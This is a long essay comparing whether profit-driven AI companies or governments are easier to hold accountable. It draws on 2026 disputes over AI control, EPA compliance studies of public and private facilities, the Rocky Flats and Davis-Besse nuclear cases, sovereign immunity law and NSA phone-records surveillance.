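# Company profit and state power over AI: which is easier to regulate?

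## The question, and what "easier to regulate" means

Private companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and governments increasingly want to direct those companies, buy from them, restrict them or own them. Some people fear the profit motive, meaning the influence of revenue, investors and competitors on a company's decisions, and would rather have the state in charge. Others fear state power, meaning a government's ability to command, punish, tax, buy and use force, whoever holds office, and would rather leave AI with firms that a state can still punish. The practical question is which of the two, once in control of AI, the public and the law can restrain more easily.

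At the start of March 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, called for a debate on a version of this question, asking who ought to hold more power over advanced AI, a government that voters elect or private companies that nobody elects. He was responding to a fight between the Pentagon and OpenAI's rival Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. According to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, Altman added that it might be better if building AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) were a government project. He also said in a question-and-answer session on X that a world in which AI companies acted as if they outranked the government terrified him, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*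 (2026).

Gizmodo replied to Altman with the headline *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* OpenAI operates in all but seven countries, so "the government" could mean Ottawa or Berlin as well as Washington, and their laws conflict. OpenAI executives have also given millions of dollars to Donald Trump, and Gizmodo's sharper point is that Altman would defer less gladly to a president he had not courted. That is a guess about motive, but whatever the motive, the donations weaken the separation between company and government that Altman's question assumes.

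Altman's emphasis shifted over the year. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that by August he was saying control of AI by a single company or government would be "very, very bad", and that trading liberty for safety had always been a net loss in the long run. SiliconANGLE reports that he disagreed with the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for more government regulation. A memo to OpenAI's staff, reported secondhand in Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, reportedly describes two acceptable outcomes, an independent global authority over the industry or a single collaborative world laboratory, and a "terrifying" one in which one company uses its AI to eliminate its competitors. The March and August positions are compatible only if a government can be more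 powerful than a company and still regulate it very little.

### Who builds it, and what hold governments have

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese frontier developers include the Alibaba-backed Moonshot AI, which published the full weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

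Governments already have considerable leverage over AI companies. US export controls decide which countries and companies may obtain the most advanced chips. Armies and ministries are customers. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), the Trump administration also reviews some models before release, giving officials up to 30 days of access under a framework it does not plan to publish. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." So a company can yield to a government when no law requires it to, and the public cannot tell what it yielded.

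The events of autumn 2026, which Austin (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, show how personal this hold can be. Trump threatened the frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. In late September their leaders signed a voluntary self-regulation accord at the White House. The next morning Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, disclosed an investigation of several signatories. Days later Trump put Ferguson on the task force that manages the government's relations with those companies.

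In an opinion piece, Austin concludes that a handful of executives and officials are deciding the matter in private, and that neither group answers to the public. Polls cited in the piece give this some support. In one, 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation, and in another, 86% would support independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The government's threat pushed in the opposite direction, toward speed. A state may have firm control over AI companies even when voters have little say in how it uses that control.

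### Three things "easier to regulate" can mean

It matters what the government does with control over AI, and on what terms it holds that control. Much of the argument ranks positions only from less government control to more, and Wiblin (2026) objects to this in a reply to critics of Anthropic. The investor Marc Andreessen had mocked people who once wanted government control of AI and now opposed it. Wiblin replies that someone can support a law letting the fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes.

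It also helps to define "regulate". People usually want accountability, meaning that an organisation must answer to someone who can find out what it did and impose a consequence. An organisation can be easy or hard to hold to account in three separate respects.

It may yield to public pressure. Customers and investors can leave, employees can refuse to take part, the press can expose what is happening, and voters can vote. These actions can sometimes change a decision without a court order.

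An organisation may be under legal constraint, meaning that an outside body can enforce a rule against the decision-maker by fine, injunction, damages or prosecution. A promise that the organisation can revise at will does not count, nor does an order that a superior can withdraw at will.

Or it may be open to monitoring, the means by which outsiders learn what an organisation does: inspection, disclosure duties, audits, whistleblowers.

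An organization can be easy to regulate in one of these ways and hard in another. Suppose a developer obeys every court order on the day it arrives. It also runs 200 safety tests on each new model but shows outsiders only the 150 that went well. Nobody sues or cancels over the other 50, because nobody outside the company knows about them. Two years later an employee leaks the full results. Customers cancel, and within a week the company withdraws the model, although it has broken no law. This company is fully bound by law and very sensitive to public pressure, but almost closed to monitoring. A ministry in its place might have published all 200 results and continued anyway, because no court could fine it and the next election was three years away.

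Monitoring has some priority, since nobody can sue or vote over conduct they don't know about. Amodei makes a related case for starting with disclosure. He argues that laws written too early risked adding pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so developers should first have to publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use that evidence to write narrower rules. The weakness of this approach is that, until those rules exist, outsiders may learn of a danger and have only public pressure to use against it.

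### The argument that companies are easier to regulate

Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An organisation changes course when someone can take away a thing it needs.
2. A company needs money, and many people can take it away. Courts can fine it or award damages, customers can leave, investors can sell.
3. A stronger body stands above the company. The state can send in inspectors, demand documents and enforce the court's order.
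4. A government agency feels all this less. Taxes fund it, it rarely has a competitor, and sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue or fine a government without its consent, may keep it out of court.
5. So a company in control of AI will yield sooner than a government in control of AI.

The fourth step has a long history in political science. In 1977 James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued in *Can the government regulate itself?* that even an efficient and responsive agency may fail when its task is to change the behaviour of another agency. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, summed up their answer as a plain no, and thought the problem had grown as governments came to rely on contractors and half-public bodies. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that such regulation is difficult because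 a public body that dislikes a rule has more reason than a firm to fight it through political channels, and because punishing a fellow agency hurts the regulator politically.

Some defenders of private development also argue that a company is less able than a state to seize lasting power. That claim looks weaker at the frontier than it does for ordinary goods, because customers can leave only if they have somewhere to go. The Strategist's article points out that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into one that no rival can close, and it treats even a market of a few dominant firms as an unacceptable concentration of power. Concentration of power here means that so few people control decisive capabilities that others can no longer check or replace them.

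The argument depends most on the third step, so that is the step the cases should test. The US government is clearly stronger than OpenAI, but it is unclear whether it will use that strength against a company it buys from, takes donations from and wants to see win a race with China.

A government can also overpower a company without regulating it. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in March that if AI comes to rival nuclear weapons, a company that builds it must either accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive. Gruber (2026) quotes the passage and reports that another journalist, Nilay Patel, called it a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber reads it as a case against rule by corporations, and remarks that Congress is missing from the affair. Wiblin grants that Thompson may be right about how powerful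 actors behave, but objects that the argument moves from predicting this conduct to accepting it. A company that the government can ruin for refusing its terms is weak, but it is under legal constraint only if someone can also hold the government to a rule.

### The argument that governments are easier to regulate

The opposing case starts from who gets a say:

1. People have most control over an organisation when they can remove its leaders.
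2. Voters can remove a government, and a constitution and independent courts limit what it may do between elections.
3. A company's directors answer to its owners. A person whom the product harms, but who owns no shares and buys nothing from the company, has no vote in it.
4. A company can also buy influence over its own rules. At the extreme this becomes regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain.
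5. So a government in control of AI will yield to the public sooner than a company in control of AI.

The core of this case, as The Strategist's article presents it, is that a state exists to serve all of its people, and a democratic state is accountable to them, while companies exist first of all to compete and deliver returns. Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, argues more bluntly in Fortune (2026) that if executives decide for themselves which lawful government uses to permit, they gain de facto control over foreign policy, and the result is a "corporatocracy". Luckey sells weapons to the government whose authority he is defending, but Wiblin reports a more careful version of the argument that does not depend on him. Even a plain contract term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting,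 and those look like decisions for elected leaders. Wiblin replies that democracy also includes the freedom to refuse work one thinks wrong, and that a state becomes less democratic when it punishes refusal.

There is at least some evidence of effort on the fourth step. News Anyway, citing The New Stack, reports that Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Lobbying is not the same as capture, and Anthropic has used some of its influence to support disclosure laws that bind it. Still, the spending shows that the companies think they can influence the rules.

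The cases can test the second step, whether voters, constitutions and courts can reach a government's own use of AI in time to change it. Voters settle hundreds of questions with one vote, and they cannot judge a secret programme they don't know about. A legislature also cannot easily write the rules in advance. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress cannot foresee the many design choices in an agency's use of AI, and that trusting the executive branch's good faith would be equally unwise. It proposes requiring the executive to obtain Congress's approval before certain high-risk deployments. This requirement would hardly be necessary if the ordinary checks already worked well.

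Each argument depends on an assumption that conflicts with the other. The argument that companies are easier to regulate requires a government strong and independent enough to discipline them, but offers little explanation of who would discipline that government. The argument that governments are easier to regulate includes the warning that companies buy influence over the state. The more they do so, the less transferring control to the state would achieve.

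### Two earlier positions

The idea that companies should lead in governing AI was respectable among people worried about AI well before the present disputes. Jade Leung defended it in a 2018 talk. She argued that states were ill-equipped to lead in the early stages because technology changes faster than legislation, national jurisdictions are too small for a global problem, and officials who lack expertise either clamp down out of fear or act too late. Private laboratories, she said, had the expertise, information and global reach. They also had a selfish reason to behave well, since badly made regulation costs them money and public anger drives away users and staff. Her best precedent came from biotechnology, where firms that synthesise DNA voluntarily began screening orders for malicious buyers a couple of years before screening became US policy.

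Leung qualified her claim by saying that companies cannot pass laws and that checking compliance often takes an independent third party. In the discussion afterwards, she conceded that some companies do not care much about safety and ethics and "can get away with it". Her claim was also about who should go first in designing the rules, not who is easier to hold to them. The nearest thing to her proposal in 2026 is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI body has no such overseer.

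In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio declines to choose between corporate and state power. He argues that no single person, corporation or government should be able to abuse the power of AGI at the expense of the common good. He wants institutions that stop corporations from using AGI to co-opt their governments, and governments from using it to oppress their own people or dominate other countries, and he thinks those institutions do not yet exist. He cites fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, as cases where profit conflicted with the public interest, and he notes that teams of lawyers find loopholes in the laws that follow. Bengio's principle is a sound standard for any arrangement, but it gives less help in deciding which of two flawed holders of power the public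 could correct sooner with the institutions that exist now.

### The four facts in each case

That question is about what happens when something goes wrong, and earlier failures can help answer it. Each of the nine cases below therefore covers the same four facts.

| Fact | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|
| Who could find out | Outsiders with a right to the information, such as inspectors, auditors or courts, and those who learned of it only through a leak or an accident |
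| Who could impose a legal penalty | Anyone with authority to fine, prosecute, award damages or order a halt, and whether they used it |
| Who could withdraw money or votes | Customers, investors, staff, legislators who control a budget, voters |
| How long correction took | The time from the start of the conduct to its end, with the date of discovery in between where the record gives one |

The first fact concerns monitoring, the second legal constraint and the third public pressure. The fourth covers two delays, one before discovery and one after, which have different causes. In the invented case of the hidden tests, discovery took two years because nobody outside could look, and correction took another week because customers could leave once they knew.

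## Public and private facilities under the same environmental laws

In the US, city-owned and investor-owned power plants are subject to the same Clean Air Act, and municipal and private water utilities must meet the same contaminant limits under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards, and state agencies do most of the daily enforcement. If public owners break these rules more often than private ones, or receive lighter penalties when they do, that supports the claim that the usual penalties affect government bodies less than they affect companies.

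Konisky and Teodoro tested the claim with EPA records. For air pollution, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. They chose these facilities because public and private ones do much the same work, which makes them easier to compare. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For drinking water, they studied all 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of them.

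Outsiders can learn a good deal about these facilities. Inspectors visit the air polluters. Water utilities must test their own water, report the results, announce violations promptly and send consumers a yearly report. The EPA puts its records online. The records are incomplete, though. A federal audit in 2011 found that states had reported fewer water violations to the EPA than had occurred.

### How large the gaps are

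For each power plant and hospital, Konisky and Teodoro recorded whether it was out of compliance at any point in the year and whether regulators had classed it as a high-priority violator, which usually means it had failed to meet a pollution standard, often persistently. For water utilities, they counted health violations, which occur when a contaminant exceeds its limit or the utility lacks a required treatment. They also counted monitoring violations, which occur when staff miss a test, do the analysis incorrectly, or report late to the regulator or the public.

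They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. For air, the other factors included whether the facility was a major source of pollution, whether it was a plant or a hospital, and its violations, inspections and penalties in the previous year. For water, they included the utility's size and age, whether it drew on groundwater, and whether it bought water from a wholesaler. Both analyses also accounted for the state, the year, and the surrounding county's racial make-up, poverty, income and unemployment.

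Public facilities did worse on all four measures:

| Measure | Average, all facilities | Absolute gap, public minus private | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with air rules during the year | just over 11% | +1 percentage point | 9% |
| High-priority air violator during the year | just over 5% | +1 percentage point | 20% |
| Drinking-water health violations per year | 0.15 | +0.02 | 14% |
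| Drinking-water monitoring violations per year | 0.69 | +0.18 | 29% |

The absolute gaps are estimates for a typical state in the last year of data, so dividing them by the averages does not exactly reproduce the relative gaps. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, which publicised the study, gives the relative percentages. "20 percent more likely" means about one more serious violator in every 100 public plants, not 20 more. The 14% gap in health violations amounts to one extra violation for every 50 years that a public utility operates.

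All four gaps are statistically significant, but a facility's past compliance predicts violations much better than its ownership does. A plant or hospital that was out of compliance one year was 52 percentage points more likely to be out of compliance the next, and being a major source of pollution added four points. Konisky and Teodoro note that controlling for last year's violations probably hides part of the effect of ownership, since a public plant's bad record may itself result from being public.

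The evidence that public violators are penalized more lightly is thinner and rests mainly on one result about fines. Public facilities that violated air rules were 20% less likely than private ones to pay a fine, a statistically significant gap of about five percentage points. They were only 1% less likely to receive any sanction, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Public water utilities that broke the rules were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement. This appears to mean three percentage points, since it matches a difference of 0.03 in probability, and it is not significant either. Konisky and Teodoro still count this result, partly because their data cover almost every facility and so leave little room for sampling error. But even with complete records, chance affects which violators a regulator pursues in a given year.

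Two further findings suggest caution about the compliance gap. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to every kind of facility that reports to the federal government, public owners still did worse, but the difference was no longer significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the wider group. In 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that public and private water systems differed little, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 analysis contains several differences and broadly agrees with theirs after allowing for the methods used.

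Ownership isn't randomly assigned. A city may own its water system because a company went broke running it. A public hospital may be the provider of last resort for people whom private hospitals turn away, and public utilities may serve poorer places that can't afford new equipment. The county figures account for some of these differences, but a utility may serve only the poorest part of a large county.

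The study records the number of violations but not how long each lasted, so it cannot show how quickly facilities corrected them. Konisky has suggested comparing how long public and private owners take to clean up sites under the federal Superfund programme for contaminated land.

### Why a fine may work on a company and fail on a city

In the usual theory of regulation, a firm obeys a rule when obeying costs less than it expects to lose by disobeying:

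C < p × F + R

C is the cost of complying, p the chance of a penalty, F its size, and R whatever else the firm expects to lose, such as customers or share value.

Suppose a private water company needs a filter that costs $1 million, and without it faces a 30% chance of a $4 million fine. Counting only the fine, the expected cost of breaking the law is $1.2 million, so the company buys the filter. If the state then cuts inspections and the chance of a fine falls to 20%, the expected cost drops to $800,000 and the company is better off breaking the law. The regulator can restore the incentive by raising the fine to $6 million, which brings the expected cost back to $1.2 million. The size of the fines in AI laws matters for the same reason.

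Now suppose the city owns the utility, which serves 20,000 households. The filter would cost each household $50. The fine would cost each household $200, so a 30% chance of it is an expected cost of $60, and the residents as a group should still want the filter. But the city council decides, and its members want to be re-elected. Suppose they would lose 600 votes by adding $50 to every bill. A fine would come two years later, be absorbed into the city budget and lose them 1,000 votes. At a 30% chance, that is an expected loss of 300 votes, so the council puts off the filter.

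Doubling the fine may not help. Few residents will know whether the city paid $4 million or $8 million, so the council might lose 1,200 votes over the larger fine, compared with 1,000 over the smaller one. The expected loss is then 360 votes, still well below 600. The council would make the same choice, and the residents who have been drinking bad water would pay twice as much in fines.

Requiring the utility to write to every household might work better. If letters saying that the water failed its tests are certain to lose the council 700 votes, the council will buy the filter. The Safe Drinking Water Act already requires utilities to tell the public about violations. Unfortunately, failures to do so count as monitoring violations, along with failures to test and report, and this is the category in which public utilities compare worst with private ones.

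Konisky and Teodoro give several reasons why, in practice, a public agency weighs the costs and benefits of compliance differently from a company. A company can raise its prices or, if it is a monopoly with regulated prices, apply for an increase through a legal process. An agency's managers must win political support for the money. An agency also rarely has to fear closure, and it has allies in the legislature. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of administrative and court fights over its Tellico Dam, it obtained an exemption from Congress.

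Regulators may have less reason to punish a public agency than a firm. Punishing a violator takes effort, which is wasted if a court or legislature overturns the penalty. Public agencies win such appeals more often than firms do, at least in the case studies that Konisky and Teodoro rely on. A regulator may also need the services of the agency it is supposed to punish, or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants. And it has fewer threats to use against a public agency, since the EPA can put a persistent polluter out of business but can't close the Navy.

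Wilson and Rachal had suggested from similar observations in *Can the government regulate itself?* that people who want more regulation may have to favour private management of daily operations, because "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". If this applies to AI, people who want strict rules for advanced AI should be wary of having the state build it.

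In *Making Government Pay*, the law professor Daryl Levinson (2000) extends the point from regulatory fines to the damages that governments owe for constitutional violations. Compensation makes sense as a deterrent if the payer minds losing money. Levinson argues that a government responds to political incentives, not market ones, so a court can't assume that an order to pay will make officials behave as a company's managers would. He concludes that lawyers need to rethink constitutional remedies with politics in mind.

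Fines may still be of some use. A city that pays a judgment has less money for roads or tax cuts, and a lawsuit puts the misconduct in the newspapers. This is why the council in the invented example lost 1,000 votes over the fine. The amount of political damage will vary from place to place, and the regulator who sets the fine does not control it.

Selling the waterworks wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Konisky cautioned, in the account from Indiana University, that privatisation can also reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015), a policy brief on the same research, lists privatisation as one of several possible remedies, along with subsidies to help public bodies comply, better incentives for regulators and more openness about what compliance costs. Voters can at least replace a council that neglects the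 water, but customers of a private monopoly can't easily buy their water elsewhere.

Private utilities also meet a condition of the theory that frontier developers may not. A firm can pass on the cost of complying without losing business only if its competitors have to comply too. A water company has no competitors in its town. An AI developer that spends three months on safety tests while a rival spends none may lose customers, and its cost of complying, C, then includes the lost business as well as the tests. To the extent that the environmental data show companies are more willing to obey than public facilities, the evidence comes from businesses under little competitive pressure to cheat.

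### The nuclear weapons plants

Most of the public bodies in these data are local. The federal government owned only 73 of the 4,277 water utilities and 15 of the 3,102 power plants. A national AI programme would be larger, more secret and closer to the armed forces than a city waterworks. The federal plants that made nuclear weapons resemble it more, and anyone who calls for governments to treat AI like nuclear weapons accepts those plants as part of the comparison.

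The Atomic Energy Commission ran those plants for nearly three decades after the Second World War. From 1954 it also had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. Congress ended this double role with a 1974 law, and in January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of commercial reactors. This gave the reactors an outside regulator with the power to close them. The weapons plants went to a separate agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy, which owned them and still largely policed their nuclear safety itself.

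Percival recounts in *Overcoming Interpretive Formalism* that after a fire in May 1969 at the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which processed plutonium for bombs, a group of Colorado scientists looked for plutonium outside the plant. They found it, but much of it came from years of contamination rather than the fire. In February 1970 they warned of a serious threat to the people of Denver. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plant and wanted its product, replied that the amounts were too "minuscule" to be a hazard. Dow Chemical, which ran the plant under contract, called the warning "just not credible".

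The public could find out in 1970 because independent scientists investigated. People near the Hanford weapons site in Washington State waited much longer. The government released radioactive pollution into the air and water there between 1944 and 1971, deliberately concealed it, and admitted this only in 1986, 42 years after the releases began.

At Rocky Flats, the long delay came between discovery and enforcement. On 6 June 1989, nineteen years after the scientists' warning, FBI agents raided the plant to seize evidence of environmental crimes. Safety problems shut it down that November. In March 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor that had succeeded Dow, pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Congressional investigators estimated that cleaning up the site could cost more than $7 billion, so the fine was about a quarter of one percent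 of that estimate.

The Department of Energy, which owned the plant and directed Rockwell's work, was not punished. Members of the grand jury complained that the US Attorney had overruled them when they wanted to indict employees of both the department and the company. In a report to the court, the jurors concluded that the department had "explicitly discouraged Rockwell from complying with environmental laws" and that Rockwell had hidden its crimes behind the department's immunity. The Justice Department said it charged no individuals because they had only followed years of company policy. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's evidence, so its conclusions are accusations, though these jurors had seen what the FBI seized.

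Having a private company run the plant helped less than Wilson and Rachal's advice might suggest. Contracts often let companies at federal sites reclaim their fines from the government. Rockwell had such a clause and waived it only as part of the plea bargain. A contractor with this protection has little reason to fear F, because the government pays it. And if the customer wants output and discourages compliance, obeying the law puts the contract at risk.

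The EPA didn't step in earlier because, according to Percival, the Justice Department maintained that the constitution does not let one executive agency sue another, since both answer to the same president. That left the EPA with "arm twisting and cajolery", in the words of a lawyer he quotes. In 1991 the Department of Energy did agree to pay a $100,000 fine for breaking a clean-up agreement, but its budget was about $20 billion a year, so the fine was equivalent to about 30 cents for a household with an income of $60,000.

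Individual officials faced a slightly greater risk of punishment. Prosecutors won convictions against civilian US Army engineers who had knowingly broken the hazardous-waste law, and an appeals court rejected the engineers' claim that the government's immunity also covered them. Percival describes such prosecutions as rare.

Congress could withdraw money, but it eventually had to provide much more, at taxpayers' expense, for a clean-up that earlier budgets had neglected. For 1993, the first Bush administration requested $5.5 billion to decontaminate the weapons complex, compared with $7 billion for the entire EPA.

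### Sovereign immunity and *Department of Energy v. Ohio*

State governments had more reason than the EPA to confront the weapons plants. Unlike the EPA, they did not share a boss with the Department of Energy, and their residents lived downwind. But sovereign immunity stood in their way. Congress can waive the federal government's immunity, but American courts read such waivers narrowly and resolve any doubt in the government's favour.

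In 1970 Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act that federal facilities must comply with state requirements just as anyone else must. Federal agencies refused to apply for state permits, and in 1976 the Supreme Court sided with them, partly because the law said "requirements" and not "all requirements". Congress put the word "all" into its new hazardous-waste law a few months later and into the air and water laws in 1977. The agencies then argued that even if they had to meet every requirement, states could not fine them for failing to.

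That argument reached the Supreme Court in a case about a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, which had released more than 300,000 pounds of uranium particles into the air over 35 years. Ohio sued in 1986. The Department of Energy conceded that the plant had contaminated soil, air and water, and the two sides settled almost everything else. By the time of the decision, reported in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the remaining dispute was whether Ohio could collect $250,000 in penalties.

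The justices distinguished coercive fines, which enforce a court order by making a polluter pay for every day it continues past a deadline, from punitive fines, which punish past violations. The department accepted that it could owe coercive fines, but the Court held that Congress had not clearly waived immunity from punitive ones under either the clean-water law or the hazardous-waste law. A federal plant that had polluted a river for ten years therefore owed the state nothing for those years. It would owe a fine only if a court ordered it to stop and it carried on, so F in the calculation above was zero until a judge had intervened.

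Ohio had argued that federal plants would never comply without the threat of punishment. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, thought this too pessimistic. He wrote that an agency that defied a court order could face fines just as heavy, and its officials might even be jailed. His reply is fair in that the law did constrain the federal government, provided that somebody sued it and won. But lawsuits take years, and Percival gives examples of the department missing commitments it had negotiated with a state. At Hanford, it agreed to a clean-up schedule in May 1989, but by January 1991 it had announced a delay of one to two years in building a key waste-treatment plant, citing doubts about whether it could move the waste there safely.

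In a dissent joined by two colleagues, Justice Byron White cited figures showing that federal facilities under this arrangement failed to comply with the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry. The Departments of Defense and Energy complied with the hazardous-waste law at a rate 10 to 15 percent lower than private industry's. Unlike Konisky and Teodoro's estimates, these figures don't adjust for differences between facilities. A plutonium plant handles more dangerous substances than an ordinary factory, so one can't attribute the whole difference to ownership. Still, the gap under the Clean Water Act is in the same direction as the gaps in the study of local facilities, and far larger.

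Congress overruled much of the decision within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 6 October 1992, lets states fine federal agencies for past breaches of the hazardous-waste law and authorises the EPA to enforce that law against other agencies. Both houses had already passed versions of the bill in 1991, the Senate by 94 votes to 3, so the ruling sped up a law already in progress. States gained the power to fine federal plants 22 years after Congress first tried to establish it in the Clean Air Act of 1970, and then only for hazardous waste. The 1992 Act did not change federal immunity under the Clean Water Act.

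The Departments of Energy and Defense argued that they couldn't fully comply because no safe treatment existed for some of their radioactive waste. To avoid a veto, Congress delayed the waiver by three years for the storage of waste that was both radioactive and otherwise hazardous, unless an existing agreement or order covered it. Private companies can't normally negotiate a new law by telling the EPA that they can't obey the current one.

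Even after the waiver, Percival doubted that the fines would do much. In 27 cases where states had sought penalties from federal facilities under the hazardous-waste law, the average was $4,750 and the smallest was $61. Bush insisted that agencies should pay from their own budgets, because a fine paid from the Justice Department's general fund for judgments would put no pressure on the agency. He had a point, but the problem of the city council arises here too. A department that pays from its own budget may ask Congress for more, and the official who caused the violation loses nothing.

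### Commercial reactors

The owner of a commercial reactor needs a licence to operate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which owns no reactors and doesn't need their output. The commission has inspectors at the site and can fine the owner or order a shutdown. The owner can challenge these decisions in court but can't claim sovereign immunity.

Critics have long accused this commission, too, of serving the industry it regulates, and its handling of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is good evidence for the charge. In late 2001 the commission's staff prepared an order to close the reactor for inspection by the end of the year, then let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost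 of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay.

An outside regulator had been lenient with a company when doing so could have led to disaster. But because the regulator was independent of the company, the company still faced penalties. FirstEnergy, the reactor's owner, paid the commission a $5.45 million fine in 2005 and agreed the next year to pay $28 million to avoid a federal prosecution. The reactor stayed shut for two years while the company replaced the lid and satisfied the commission that it could run the plant safely.

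## US telephone surveillance and the companies that carried it out

The government hired a private company to do its work at Rocky Flats and agreed to cover the company's fines. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for US intelligence, made a similar arrangement with phone companies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The companies gave the agency records of Americans' calls, and when customers sued, Congress ended the lawsuits.

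### How the programme worked

President George W. Bush authorised the collection in October 2001 without asking a court, claiming that his wartime powers allowed it. The companies handed over metadata (which number called which, when and for how long), but not what anyone said. In May 2006 the government moved the programme to a new legal basis, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask a court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation.

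The request went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to approve spying inside the US. It meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts couldn't know in advance which calls would connect one terrorist to another, and so needed them all. It also argued that under *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision, callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial because they have already shared those numbers with the phone company. The surveillance court agreed and renewed its orders about every ninety days.

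The fullest public account of what followed is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes. An NSA analyst could start from a "seed" number if there was reasonable suspicion that it belonged to a terrorist. The analyst could then look at the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number has 75 new contacts, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012.

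The court depended on the NSA to report its own mistakes. In early 2009 it learned that, for more than two years, the agency had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For some months he made the NSA seek approval for individual searches, but he let the collection continue. In August 2013, seven years after its first order, the court wrote its first opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme.

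Few members of Congress knew much about the surveillance. At first the White House briefed only a handful of leaders. The intelligence and judiciary committees later learned more, and the Justice Department prepared a classified summary for every member before Congress voted to renew Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the summary with other House members, so new members voted on a programme that many of them had never heard of. Senator Ron Wyden, who did know about it, warned that year that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had interpreted the law, but secrecy rules kept him from saying more. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". He later apologised, and nobody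 prosecuted him.

### Why lawsuits failed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in January 2006. The suit, *Hepting v. AT&T*, covered both call records and internet traffic. Its evidence was unusually good because Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described a room in San Francisco where equipment copied customers' internet traffic for the NSA.

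The government asked the judge to dismiss the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If neither side can argue its case without that evidence, the court may dismiss the lawsuit. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, when widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little that looked like a military secret.

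In July 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss *Hepting*, reasoning that the government and AT&T had already said too much in public for the whole subject to be a secret.

Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008, which required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. Companies were protected even if the assurance was wrong, and the immunity covered surveillance as far back as September 2001. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases under the act in June 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal in 2012.

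Supporters of immunity reasonably argued that a company can't easily check a president's secret legal claims in an emergency, and that if it pays damages for trusting them, it may refuse lawful requests next time. Customers could still sue the government, which had made the decision. Some did in *Jewel v. NSA*, which ran from 2008 to 2022. The courts never decided whether the surveillance was legal, because state secrets prevented the plaintiffs from proving their case.

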